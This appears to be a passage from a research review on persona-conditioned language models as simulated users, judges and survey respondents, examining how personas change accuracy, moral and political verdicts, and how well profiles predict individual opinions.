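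*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei et al., 2024) tested 162 roles on models from four families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, using 2,410 multiple-choice questions. No role significantly improved average accuracy over a prompt without one, and a few lowered it. A role from the same field as the question, such as a lawyer for a legal question, raised accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points compared with roles from other fields.

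Accuracy improved a great deal when the researchers picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. They also tried to predict the best role in advance, for example by training a classifier, but most of their methods did little better than choosing a role at random, and with Qwen2.5-72B they did worse than random.

Luck could explain both findings. Suppose a model usually gets a question wrong, but each new role gives it an independent 2% chance of getting it right. The probability that at least one of 162 roles succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁶², or about 96%. Picking the best role afterwards would then make the model look far more accurate, even though no role adds useful information about the question. Real roles aren't independent, but a little irregular variation is enough to make such a search look promising.

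Results also vary with the format of the prompt. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested 41 personas on five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They combined four ways of stating the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures, giving 48 settings. The personas with the highest and lowest accuracy changed from one setting to another. Researchers who used only one setting could therefore conclude that a model reasons better as a lawyer than as a biologist, then get a different result after rewording the instructions.

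Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy under a given persona differed by only 1.6 points, on average, between two settings. But of the questions it got right in at least one of the 48 settings, it missed 53% in at least one other. That share includes questions missed only once, so it can be high even if few answers change between any two settings. A question that a model answers correctly 98.5% of the time has only a 48% chance of being answered correctly in all 48 independent attempts (0.985⁴⁸ ≈ 0.48). Accuracy changed little between settings even though individual answers flipped both from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

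Answers to mathematics and commonsense questions were the least stable, while answers to history and cultural questions were the most stable. Mathematics questions have some of the clearest right answers, so having a right answer doesn't by itself keep a model's response the same. The type of persona made little difference. All five models are small by current standards, and the relevance study suggests that larger ones would be more stable.

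Personas can also have a large effect that is useful in one setting and harmful in another. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had five medical models decide whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Telling the models that they were emergency physicians or nurses raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on 1,466 patients with a suspected stroke or a related condition. On 201 routine cases, the same personas often lowered accuracy, by about 10 points. These effects largely cancelled out in the combined results, probably because the researchers gave the two settings more equal weight than a plain average over all cases, which the emergency patients would dominate.

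The models' clinical knowledge might not have improved at all, because a persona that only made them more likely to recommend emergency care would produce the same pattern. That recommendation is usually right for a suspected stroke and often wrong for a minor complaint. In the earlier formula, the persona would change the constant b but not the models' assessment of the symptoms.

Calling the persona cautious or bold didn't reliably control this tendency. As a cautious emergency physician, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B classified 72% of cases as emergencies, compared with 69% as a bold one. MedGemma-27B and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B sent more patients to the emergency department as the bold physician than as the cautious one. Either behaviour makes some sense, since a bold doctor might act quickly or might risk sending someone home. A researcher who wants a particular behaviour should therefore describe it in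 the prompt instead of relying on an adjective.

These results show that personas can change factual judgments, but they give little reason to expect the changes to resemble differences between people. A profile that turns a right answer into a wrong one raises the flip rate, but unless the person described would make the same mistake, the simulation has become less accurate both factually and as a representation of that person.

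### When a verdict should stay put

Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who reads it. If the verdicts will be used to train an assistant, a simulated user should reject a wrong dosage regardless of its persona, and it is a defect if the persona prompt changes the verdict to favor the wrong answer. The right verdict is harder to determine when the aim is to predict what people will choose, because some people would miss the error.

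The causes of annotator disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found give some idea of how often this happens. The table lists the ones most relevant to correctness and helpfulness.

| Cause of the disagreement | Share in MultiPref | Share in HelpSteer2 | Should the verdict depend on the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request allows several readings | 20% | 22% | Yes, on what the person meant |
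| The answers assume different levels of knowledge | 10% | 10% | Yes, on what the person knows |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Often, because people disagree about what is acceptable |
| An answer contains an error or is badly garbled | 14% | 24% | No for training, but sometimes for prediction |

Disagreements involving an error make up an estimated 5% to 6% of all pairs in both collections, based on multiplying the shares in the last row by the overall rates of disagreement (39% and 24%). A simulated user that rejected every error would therefore match people's preferences almost as well on everyday requests. The estimate is rough because it rests on a small sample of disagreements, and people may disagree over errors more often in specialised fields.

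The other causes are good reasons for a judge to change its verdict. In one HelpSteer2 request, a user tells the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server's qualities in the first person, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. A programmer who wants to practise commands needs the second, while someone writing a playful introduction to databases might prefer the first. Both answers follow the request, but which one helps more depends on the user's purpose, which the request doesn't mention.

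A reader's knowledge also affects which answer is more helpful. Another person asks for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that quantum theory seems to describe as both alive and dead. One answer mentions the Copenhagen interpretation, one account of what quantum theory means, while the other refers more generally to applying quantum mechanics. The first might suit a physics student but confuse a reader who has only heard the phrase in conversation. If a profile changes the verdict here, it changes a judgment about helpfulness for a sensible reason, and neither verdict is wrong.

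A model's default can hide these differences by favouring one kind of help. Zhang and colleagues tested a language-model judge, without a profile, on MultiPref pairs where people disagreed and one answer complied with a potentially harmful request while the other refused. The judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, with the rest ties. On ambiguous requests, it scored answers that covered several readings 8.48 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked what the user meant 6.94. This default disadvantages someone who would rather answer a quick question than read three possible solutions.

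The judge was not much less likely to name a winner when annotators disagreed. On MultiPref, it named one for 74% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, it did so for 57% of the divisive pairs and 65% of the others. So an unchanged verdict under a new profile isn't evidence that people would agree, because the judge's default verdict can be just as decisive when they don't.

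Experts disagree about helpfulness and safety too. Abdullahi and colleagues asked three clinicians to compare answers that medical models had written under different personas, using cases where three language-model judges had unanimously ranked one persona's answer above the others. The clinicians' agreement on safety was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.43, and they reported low confidence in 95.9% of their responses about the quality of the reasoning. The better answer was often not obvious to them, so their judgments don't establish that the language-model judges' verdicts were correct.

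Three answers to the question about Schrödinger's cat could test whether a judge distinguishes an error from a poor fit. The first would be simple and accurate, the second technical and accurate, and the third as simple as the first but with the false claim that physicists have carried out the experiment with live cats. With a twelve-year-old's profile, the judge should prefer the first answer to the second, and a physics student's profile may reverse that choice. A judge that produces training data should prefer the first answer to the third under both profiles. Many real twelve-year-olds might enjoy the story about live cats and not suspect that it was false, so researchers would have to ask them in order to predict which answer they would pick.

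## Political and moral questions when the profile states a position

A model that simulates people faithfully has to give different verdicts for people who disagree on a contested value question. This is easiest when the profile states the person's position, for example that they are a progressive. Models then often change their verdicts substantially, sometimes by more than the people described differ from one another. Most of the evidence comes from dilemmas and survey questions rather than preference pairs, so it shows that a stated position can change a model's choices, but not how often it would reverse a comparison of two assistants' answers.

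### Whom a driverless car should spare

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot save everyone. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) put 10,000 such dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and the small model Llama 2 7B. The models answered without a persona and then under 14 personas, which formed seven contrasting pairs such as old and young, or conservative and progressive. Each persona was one short phrase, such as "a conservative person".

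The dilemmas test nine preferences, including whether to spare the young over the old, people over pets, or people of high social status over people of low status. The researchers measured each preference with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average difference that a characteristic makes to someone's chance of survival. For social status,

AMCE = P(survives | high status) − P(survives | low status).

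The AMCE ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. A model that spares the high-status person in 62% of direct comparisons has an AMCE of 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24.

To compare two opposed personas, the researchers treated each persona's nine AMCEs as coordinates and calculated the distance between the two points. They call this the Moral Decision Distance:

MDD = √[ Σᵢ (AMCEᵢ⁽¹⁾ − AMCEᵢ⁽²⁾)² ],

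where i runs over the nine preferences and the numbers in brackets mark the two personas. A distance of 0.48 could come from a difference of 0.16 on every preference. It could also come from one preference alone, if the first persona spared the high-status person 62% of the time and the second 38%.

GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, while its other pairs were fairly close. Random variation can't explain that distance, because it would typically produce one of about 0.13 or less if the dilemmas were spread evenly over the nine preferences. Among the human participants, age and gender made the most difference, and conservatives and progressives barely differed.

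Social status accounted for much of the gap between GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas. The conservative persona favoured high-status people and the progressive persona favoured low-status people, which reversed the model's default. None of the human groups reversed any of the nine preferences.

The political personas also didn't bring GPT-4o closer to the people they described. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of distance to compare the model with human participants. GPT-4o's default was 0.852 from the average participant, its conservative persona was 0.901 from real conservatives, and its progressive persona was 1.160 from real progressives. Since real progressives chose much like everyone else, the default would probably have predicted them better than the progressive persona did. GPT-3.5 moved closer to people under all of its 14 personas except the conservative one.

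The human groups may have held milder political views than the personas. Participants placed themselves on a sliding political scale, and many chose a point near the middle, whereas the prompt described the persona simply as conservative or progressive. That could explain why the gap was larger between the personas than between the human groups, but it doesn't easily explain why the progressive persona reversed a preference that real progressives shared with conservatives.

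### Blame in everyday disputes

A political label had less effect on judgments of disputes between partners, friends and relatives. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 such disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases on which human annotators had split evenly. Four models judged the cases as 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. They rated blame on a scale from 1 (firmly on the person who posted) to 5 (on the other people involved).

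Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least, and authoritarian-right personas most. But with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, the average rating stayed below 3 for every group. On average, the personas changed how much these models blamed the author but not which side they blamed. Individual verdicts still conflicted, and the researchers used those conflicts to set up debates between personas.

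The effect of personality comes partly from the ideology stated in the profile. The profile of a very open person includes liberal views, and the profile of a closed person includes a tendency to be conservative. The study therefore can't show how much a personality trait would matter if the profile left politics out.

Telling the model to take a side in the dispute mattered more than giving it an ideology. With a sample of 100 personas, GPT-4o's average rating was 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 when it imagined being the author and 1.82 when it imagined being the author's opponent. Ideology probably had less influence because it has little bearing on who was right in a quarrel over, say, a cancelled visit. The forum data don't include the annotators' politics, so nobody can use them to check whether real conservatives blame the author more in these cases.

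### Stating moral values instead of a political label

A profile can also state what someone values and leave the model to infer their politics. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, answers to a moral questionnaire that either endorsed or rejected a value such as loyalty or care for others. The models then responded to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

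The table gives the average shift between rejecting and endorsing each value. Positive numbers mean a move to the economic right or towards social authoritarianism. In the first condition the moral answers were the model's own, and in the second they belonged to another person whose responses the model had to predict. The last column comes from a survey of 100 people.

| Moral value | Answering in the first person (economic, social) | Predicting another person (economic, social) | Real people (economic, social) |
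|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8, −3.7 | −5.9, −4.9 | – |
| Fairness | −6.5, −3.9 | −6.4, −4.8 | – |
| Loyalty | 1.8, 5.4 | 1.8, 6.6 | – |
| Authority | 2.9, 6.8 | 2.8, 7.5 | – |
| Purity | 0.6, 4.8 | 0.0, 5.3 | – |
| Utilitarianism | 2.4, 2.0 | 2.8, 2.8 | 0.8, 1.9 |
| Deontology | −1.5, −0.7 | −1.1, −1.5 | −1.3, −1.5 |

Utilitarians judge actions by their total benefit, and deontologists judge them by duties and rules. For both positions, the models' average shifts went in the same direction as the differences between real people. The deontology shift was also about the right size, especially when the models predicted another person's answers. But the economic shift for utilitarianism was three to four times the human difference.

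That excess doesn't prove the models exaggerated, because their profiles were more extreme than the people's answers. Yuan and colleagues counted a person as endorsing utilitarianism if they gave the utilitarian answer to most of the questions, while a model's profile contained the utilitarian answer to every question. The survey didn't cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity, so the largest shifts in the table can't be compared with a human figure.

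The wording of the task changed the results too. When Yuan and colleagues asked the models to act as a political strategist and pick the response most likely to appeal to a voter with these values, the social shift for authority rose from 7.5 to 9.3. Asking which answer would win a person over may therefore produce more partisan judgments than asking which answer the person would choose.

### More divided than real partisans

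Newer models still exaggerate the differences between political parties. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) wrote profiles of respondents to three American surveys, giving each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B answered questions from all three surveys as these people, and GPT-6.1-Sol answered questions from one.

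The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. Answers within each simulated party also varied too little, with a standard deviation 41% to 91% of that among real respondents. Because of these two errors, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones.

The two errors compound. If two parties are equally large, their average answers are g apart and the standard deviation within each is s, then party explains this share of the variance:

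R² = (g/2)² / [(g/2)² + s²].

If real Democrats and Republicans were one point apart on a seven-point question, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each party, party would explain 10% of the variance. GPT-6.1-Sol multiplied the gap between parties by 2.23 and the standard deviation within them by 0.41. In this example, those changes would raise the share explained by party to 77%.

GPT-6.1-Sol was further from real people than the other two models on all of these measures. Part of the reason may be that it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which would make it easier to keep the answers consistent. Qwen and Gemma answered each question separately and still exaggerated.

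Simulated opinions on unrelated issues were also correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly as people's opinions are. The simulations would therefore contain too few Republicans who want stricter climate policy and too few Democrats who want lower taxes. Preference data from these simulations would overstate how much the parties disagree and hide much of the disagreement within them.

### Simulated citizens in discussion

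In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) tested whether simulated people with conflicting values also respond to one another as real people do. The human comparison comes from citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a policy question. Before and after the discussion, participants rate considerations, such as whether an old bridge is irreplaceable heritage, and rank several policies. Flechtner had groups of five language-model agents do the same.

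Agents without profiles started with very similar views. The average distance between two agents' standardised survey answers was about 7.5, compared with roughly 18.8 for people in twelve assemblies. For a pilot on three topics, Flechtner sorted the real participants into five clusters by their ratings of the considerations. A model then turned each cluster's five most distinctive ratings into a profile that described a viewpoint but included no demographic facts. When each agent had one of these profiles, the starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure.

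The way Flechtner built the groups helps explain why they were so divided. Each profile emphasised what set its cluster apart from the average participant, and every cluster got one agent regardless of its size. On energy policy, the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so three of the five agents represented only 5 of the 29 participants. A group that reflected the clusters' sizes would have had more agents with similar views.

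Discussion also changed the agents differently from people. Flechtner measured agreement between two participants as the correlation between their answers. Among people, agreement rose by 0.077 on considerations and by 0.104 on policies. Among the agents with profiles, it rose by 0.066 on considerations but didn't measurably change on policies (−0.008).

Another measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, compares the two kinds of agreement:

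DRI = 1 − (2/n) Σ |ρ(considerations) − ρ(policies)|,

where the sum runs over all n pairs of participants and ρ is the correlation between two participants' answers. The index is 1 if every pair agrees about policies exactly as much as about considerations. It rose by 0.099 in the human assemblies. In the persona groups it fell by 0.058, which is not a significant change.

Flechtner suggests that the agents adjusted their considerations to match their preferred policies, but then the index should have risen. The instructions may have contributed, since they told each agent to keep to its viewpoint throughout, and the second survey showed the agent its earlier answers. Even this doesn't explain why the considerations changed, because the profiles specified those considerations. With only 60 discussions and two models, the pilot can't settle the question.

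Researchers who collect a single verdict from each simulated user don't need the users to respond realistically to an argument. The users' starting positions matter more for this purpose, and these profiles produced more disagreement than the assemblies did.

### Real value conflict or stereotype

A model could change its verdicts because it represents a real conflict between people's values, or because it reproduces a stereotype of the persona's political label. If it represents the real conflict, conservative and progressive personas should differ most on the questions that most divide real conservatives and progressives, and personas with the same label should still vary. If it reproduces a stereotype, the two groups of personas should also differ on questions where the real groups agree, and personas with the same label should be more alike than real people who share it.

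On this test, the preference for high or low social status in the Moral Machine looks like a stereotype, as does the lack of variety within parties that Bang and colleagues found. The results of Yuan and colleagues fit a real value conflict better, at least for utilitarianism and deontology. A stereotype can also get the direction of a difference right but its size wrong, which would fit most of these results.

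In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) looked for stereotypes in how opinions change. Their human data come from 526 American voters who, in a 2019 deliberation, answered a survey, read balanced briefings, discussed the issues and answered the survey again. Five models played all or a sample of these voters, using profiles with party and 12 other attributes, and answered before and after reading the briefings.

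Five of the questions were about people on the other side of politics, for instance whether they know enough. The real voters' hostility toward these people fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Who answered | Change in hostility after the briefing |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

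Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models follow a stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. GPT-5.1's results give this conclusion some support. When the questions named a party, the model's personas became more critical of the opposing party (+0.24) and much less critical of their own (−1.09), which fits a stereotype of partisans.

Other results fit less well. With GPT-5.1, hostility rose most among independents (+0.69), who have no opposing party. Gemini's personas became less critical of the other party (−0.34) and more critical of their own (+0.42). Wali and Tayyab call the Gemini result favouritism towards one's own party, but it is closer to the opposite if they scored both sets of questions in the same direction.

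In a control condition, the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less hostile by 0.75 points after reading articles on irrelevant subjects such as pasta and chess. More than half of Gemini's drop of 1.36 may therefore have nothing to do with the political briefing. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the real voters talked with one another and heard from experts, while the models only read.

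Wali and Tayyab also swapped the party labels and kept the other 12 attributes the same. This altered the change in hostility by 0.38 points for profiles with typically Democratic attributes, but by only 0.13 for typically Republican ones. Differences in the other attributes altered it by 0.23 to 0.28 points when the label stayed the same, so the model responds to both the label and the other attributes.

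A more direct test would compare a bare label with a description of what the person believes. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) includes this comparison: some of its personas give only an ideological label, and others describe economic and social principles over several sentences. Researchers would also need answers from real people who hold those principles. If the description brought the model closer to those people's answers than the label did, the label's extra effect would probably come from stereotypes. Descriptions are also longer than labels, and length alone could change the answers, but *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) tested a neutral text of the same length and found that prompt length didn't explain the political shifts it measured.

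### When a stated position has little effect

Sometimes a stated position stops the model from answering. In the Moral Machine study, Llama 2 gave a usable answer to 93% of dilemmas without a persona, but to only 36% as a progressive, 7% as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person. With so few answers, random variation alone could produce a distance of nearly 0.4 between its conservative and progressive personas. Llama 2 is an old model, but any study that drops refusals can run into the same problem, because the remaining dilemmas may not be typical.

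Small models can also stay close to their defaults. Yuan and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, changed sides on the fewest political propositions when its moral profile changed. The 32-billion-parameter model changed sides most often, more than the 72-billion-parameter model, so size alone doesn't determine how strongly a model responds to a profile.

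Some positions give the model too little information to answer from. Deontology produced the smallest shifts in first-person answers, and the 12 models' answers often shifted in different directions. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well the models' stated reasons reflected the value in the profile. On a scale from 1 to 5, the reasons scored about 4.4 for care and about 1.9 for deontology. A belief in keeping promises and following rules implies little about tax rates, so a small shift may be appropriate.

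When a model compares two complete answers, style can outweigh even a clearly stated position, as it tended to for the judges that Ghate and colleagues tested. Survey options are usually only a few words long, so style doesn't compete with the position in the same way. Survey experiments therefore probably overstate how reliably a stated position would determine which of two assistants' answers a model prefers.

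## Contested questions when the position must be inferred

Most profiles give demographic facts, a life story or answers to other questions, but not the person's view on the question at hand. The model has to guess whether this person would prefer, say, the answer that defends rent control or the one that attacks it. With such profiles, models usually match people's own answers only slightly better than with no profile, and sometimes worse.

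There are three possible causes. The profile may be uninformative, because people who fit it disagree about the question as much as everyone else does. The model may fail to use an informative profile. Or it may be able to guess the person's position but still give its default answer. A better model helps only if the profile is informative, so it makes sense to start with how well profiles predict positions without a language model.

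### How much a regression can predict from a profile

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, took ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness, irony or social acceptability. Every dataset included demographic facts about the raters, and some also covered attitudes or habits, such as which kinds of websites they used. For each dataset, they fitted a mixed-effects regression,

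yᵢⱼ = α + β·xᵢ + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where yᵢⱼ is the rating that person i gives text j, and xᵢ lists the person's characteristics. The term uⱼ captures how high text j scores with everybody, and εᵢⱼ is whatever remains. Without uⱼ, a group that happened to receive nastier posts would look stricter than it is.

The marginal R² is the share of all variation in the ratings that the characteristics explain:

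R² (marginal) = Var(β·x) / [Var(β·x) + Var(u) + Var(ε)].

The conditional R² adds Var(u) to the numerator, so the difference between it and the marginal R² is the share of variance that depends on the text. Across the ten datasets, the marginal R² ranged from 0.005 to 0.106. For comparison, when Hu and Collier predicted how 2,728 Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, the characteristics explained 0.72 of the variance.

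Part of that gap comes from differences between the texts. Almost everyone rates a racist slur as more toxic than a weather report, and no fact about the raters could explain that variation. The last column below leaves out the variation between texts and shows how much of the disagreement about the same text the characteristics explain.

| What people judged | Explained by the person's characteristics | Explained by the text | Unexplained | Share of same-text disagreement explained |
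|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability (87 countries) | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% | 1% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% | 3% |
| Social bias in posts | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% | 11% |
| Social acceptability (mostly US) | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% | 15% |
| Toxicity (largest dataset) | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% | 14% |
| Presidential vote | 71.9% | – | 28.1% | 72% |

The highest of the ten is therefore about 15%, far below the 72% for the vote. But the prediction of the vote also used attitudes and behaviour, which are much closer to a stated position than age or race is. So the 72% doesn't show that demographic facts alone predict a person's politics well.

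A linear regression also misses interactions, for instance if religion matters more among older people. Hu and Collier therefore treat it as a weak baseline that a good language model might beat. Some of the unexplained variation in answers may come from experiences or moral beliefs that nobody recorded, and some may come from carelessness.

### How much of this the models recover

Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, then predicted individual ratings in four of the datasets, with and without the rater's characteristics. On average, including these characteristics improved at least one measure in every dataset, but it helped GPT-4 little. On one set of toxicity ratings, GPT-4's average error rose from 0.70 to 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Its agreement with people clearly improved only on irony, where kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.20.

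The largest improvement can't all come from information about the raters. On those toxicity ratings, Llama-2-70B's predictions explained 17% of the variance without profiles and 40% with them, but the raters' characteristics accounted for only 3% in the regression. This version of Llama had no chat training, so the longer prompt may have helped it treat the task as a rating, in which case a scrambled profile might have helped just as much.

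To test what happens when profiles are informative, Hu and Collier used the survey that had supplied the votes. They chose 21 questions, such as whether gay and lesbian couples should be allowed to adopt, and combined each with two sets of characteristics. For each combination, they compared the variance explained by the regression with that explained by a model given only the profiles of 600 respondents.

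The model explained more of the variance in respondents' answers on questions where the regression explained more. Tulu-2-DPO-70B, an open model built on Llama 2, captured 81% of the variance that the regression explained, even though the regression was fitted to the respondents' answers and the model had seen none of them. At that rate, if the regression explained 60% of the variance on a question, the model would explain roughly 49%. When the regression explained less than 10%, the model often explained none.

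Nearly all of the ten rating datasets fall below that 10% line, so uninformative profiles are a good explanation for most of the small effects there. They don't fully explain the result on irony, where the regression attributed 9% of the variance to the raters but profiles raised the models' explained variance by only one percentage point on average.

The models are old, so current ones may exceed Tulu's 81%. The regression is the more lasting part of the study because it measures the people and doesn't depend on any language model.

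### Frequent small disagreements

Hu and Collier also found that profiles helped most on texts where people often disagree, but only by a little. They sorted texts by the entropy and standard deviation of their ratings. Entropy is the measure of spread used earlier for website designs, here with base-2 logarithms and without dividing by log k. Unlike the standard deviation, it ignores how far apart the ratings are. These invented sets of five ratings, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), show the difference.

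| Ratings | Entropy | Standard deviation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 | Rare and small |
| 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.72 | 1.60 | Rare but large |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1.52 | 0.75 | Frequent but small |
| 0, 0, 2, 4, 4 | 1.52 | 1.79 | Frequent and large |

With four open models of 70 billion parameters, profiles reduced the average error most on texts like the one in the third row. On toxicity, the improvement was significantly larger for these texts than for the other three groups. On politeness, it was also the largest, though not every comparison was significant. Hu and Collier attribute this to the model guessing near the average when it has no profile. With a profile, it can move its guess from 2 to 3 for a particular person, but it rarely moves from 0 to 4.

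The same result could appear if the model doesn't distinguish between people at all and adding any profile shifts its ratings in the same way for everybody. Suppose a model rates both of the last two texts 4 for everybody without a profile and 2 for everybody with one. The average error falls from 1.8 to 0.6 on the third text, but only from 2.0 to 1.6 on the fourth, so profiles appear to help most where disagreement was frequent and small. In the main experiment on the same toxicity data, profiles reduced the average error by 0.22 points without improving kappa or the explained variance, which fits a general shift of this sort.

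Either way, the finding is discouraging for contested values. The people who matter most on such questions hold opposite views far from the average, like the raters in the fourth row, and a small shift from the average won't reverse a choice between answers that take opposite sides.

### Eight facts about a survey respondent

Small models seem to benefit little from demographic facts on questions about values. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) used 31 World Values Survey questions and the records of more than 2,300 Americans. Each profile gave a respondent's gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity, but not party or ideology. Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B answered every question with and without the profile.

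| | Exact matches without a profile | Exact matches with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would have matched 27.3% of the answers. Neither change is significant, although the abstract refers to significantly worse performance "in many cases". Accuracy barely changed on most questions but changed more on a few. For example, both models gave the respondent's exact answer about confidence in the United Nations more often with profiles. Llama's average distance from the respondents' answers to that question did not improve, so its remaining mistakes must have been at least as large on average as before.

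A net change of less than one point is compatible with many flips in both directions, as in the earlier formula t − a, and with two of the three causes. Taday Morocho and colleagues didn't report how well a regression would predict the answers from the same eight facts. If it did no better than the models, the profiles were uninformative, and if it did much better, the models failed to use them. Both models are also small, and Hu and Collier found that models of 7 and 13 billion parameters were much worse than larger ones at using informative profiles.

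### Twins built from 500 answers

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used very detailed profiles. Each "digital twin" was GPT-4.1 prompted with one American's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters covering demographics, personality, reasoning tests and economic choices. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including which articles they would share and which jobs they would apply for.

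The researchers scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, so it measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
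| No profile | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The correlation without a profile isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question. The long profiles improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points over the demographic ones, which was not significant, but they raised the correlation more. On one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.56 while accuracy went from 0.892 to 0.907. With the earlier answers, the model could better predict who felt less in control than others, even though its estimates were hardly closer to the actual ratings.

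Peng and colleagues found significantly lower correlations on outcomes where one answer is more socially acceptable and on political outcomes, even though the profiles included party and ideology. This is consistent with how well Hu and Collier could predict a vote, because a vote for president follows party closely, while many political questions don't. In one of Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, for instance, twins were more favourable than their human counterparts to people who donate to both parties, an attitude that a party label does little to predict. The comparison of domains was exploratory and covers only those 19 studies, so it gives reason to expect difficulty with politics but doesn't establish how much.

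GPT-4.1's default answers also seem to influence the twins' answers. On average, a twin's answer differed by 0.175 of the scale from the answer GPT-4.1 gave with no profile, and by 0.252 from the answer of the person it simulated. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the base model still outweighs the personal information.

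These two results alone don't establish that. If the best possible predictions correlate with people's answers at 0.2, their standard deviation should be only 20% of that of the answers, because a good forecaster with little information stays near the average. A judge that reports its uncertainty could show how little information it has without giving everybody the same verdict. But the forecaster should still get the average right. The twins' average answer was off by about a third of a standard deviation, and it differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also tended to give more socially acceptable answers than people did. Missing information about individuals doesn't explain these errors as easily, and they fit a default that shifts answers in a particular direction.

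Newer models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't solve the problem. The highest correlation was 0.232, with GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero. A summary a tenth as long as the full profile worked about as well.

Peng and colleagues describe an earlier project with more encouraging results, which built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews about their lives. The twins predicted answers to a standard American social survey 85% as accurately as people repeated their own answers two weeks later or on another occasion. The project also reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person. If nearly everybody approves of vaccinating children and disapproves of drunk driving, a twin that gives the average answer to every question will correlate well with any one person across questions, even though it can't tell two people apart.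 The correlation across people is the relevant one for simulating disagreement.

### Groups that differ in human data

Another approach starts with groups known to disagree. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, defined groups by up to four characteristics, such as age, education, income and religiosity. They measured the average distance between each pair of groups' answers and kept the pairs that differed most. Language models then answered as members of each group. If the simulation preserved human disagreement, the groups furthest apart in the human data should also have been furthest apart in the simulation.

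| Model | Political and social opinions | Moral Machine | Website appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base version | 0.30 | 0.09 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.26 | −0.07 | – |
| Qwen-72B, base version | 0.14 | −0.07 | – |
| Qwen-72B, instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-90B, base version | −0.26 | −0.29 | – |
| Llama-3.2-90B, instruction-tuned | −0.26 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | −0.37 |

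The numbers are correlations between human and simulated distances. A faithful simulation would score close to 1, and none of the models comes near that. The website column is especially relevant to the claim about surface preferences because a website's appeal is a matter of taste. The two models tested on both tasks did better on websites than on political opinions, but no model's correlation for websites was above 0.10.

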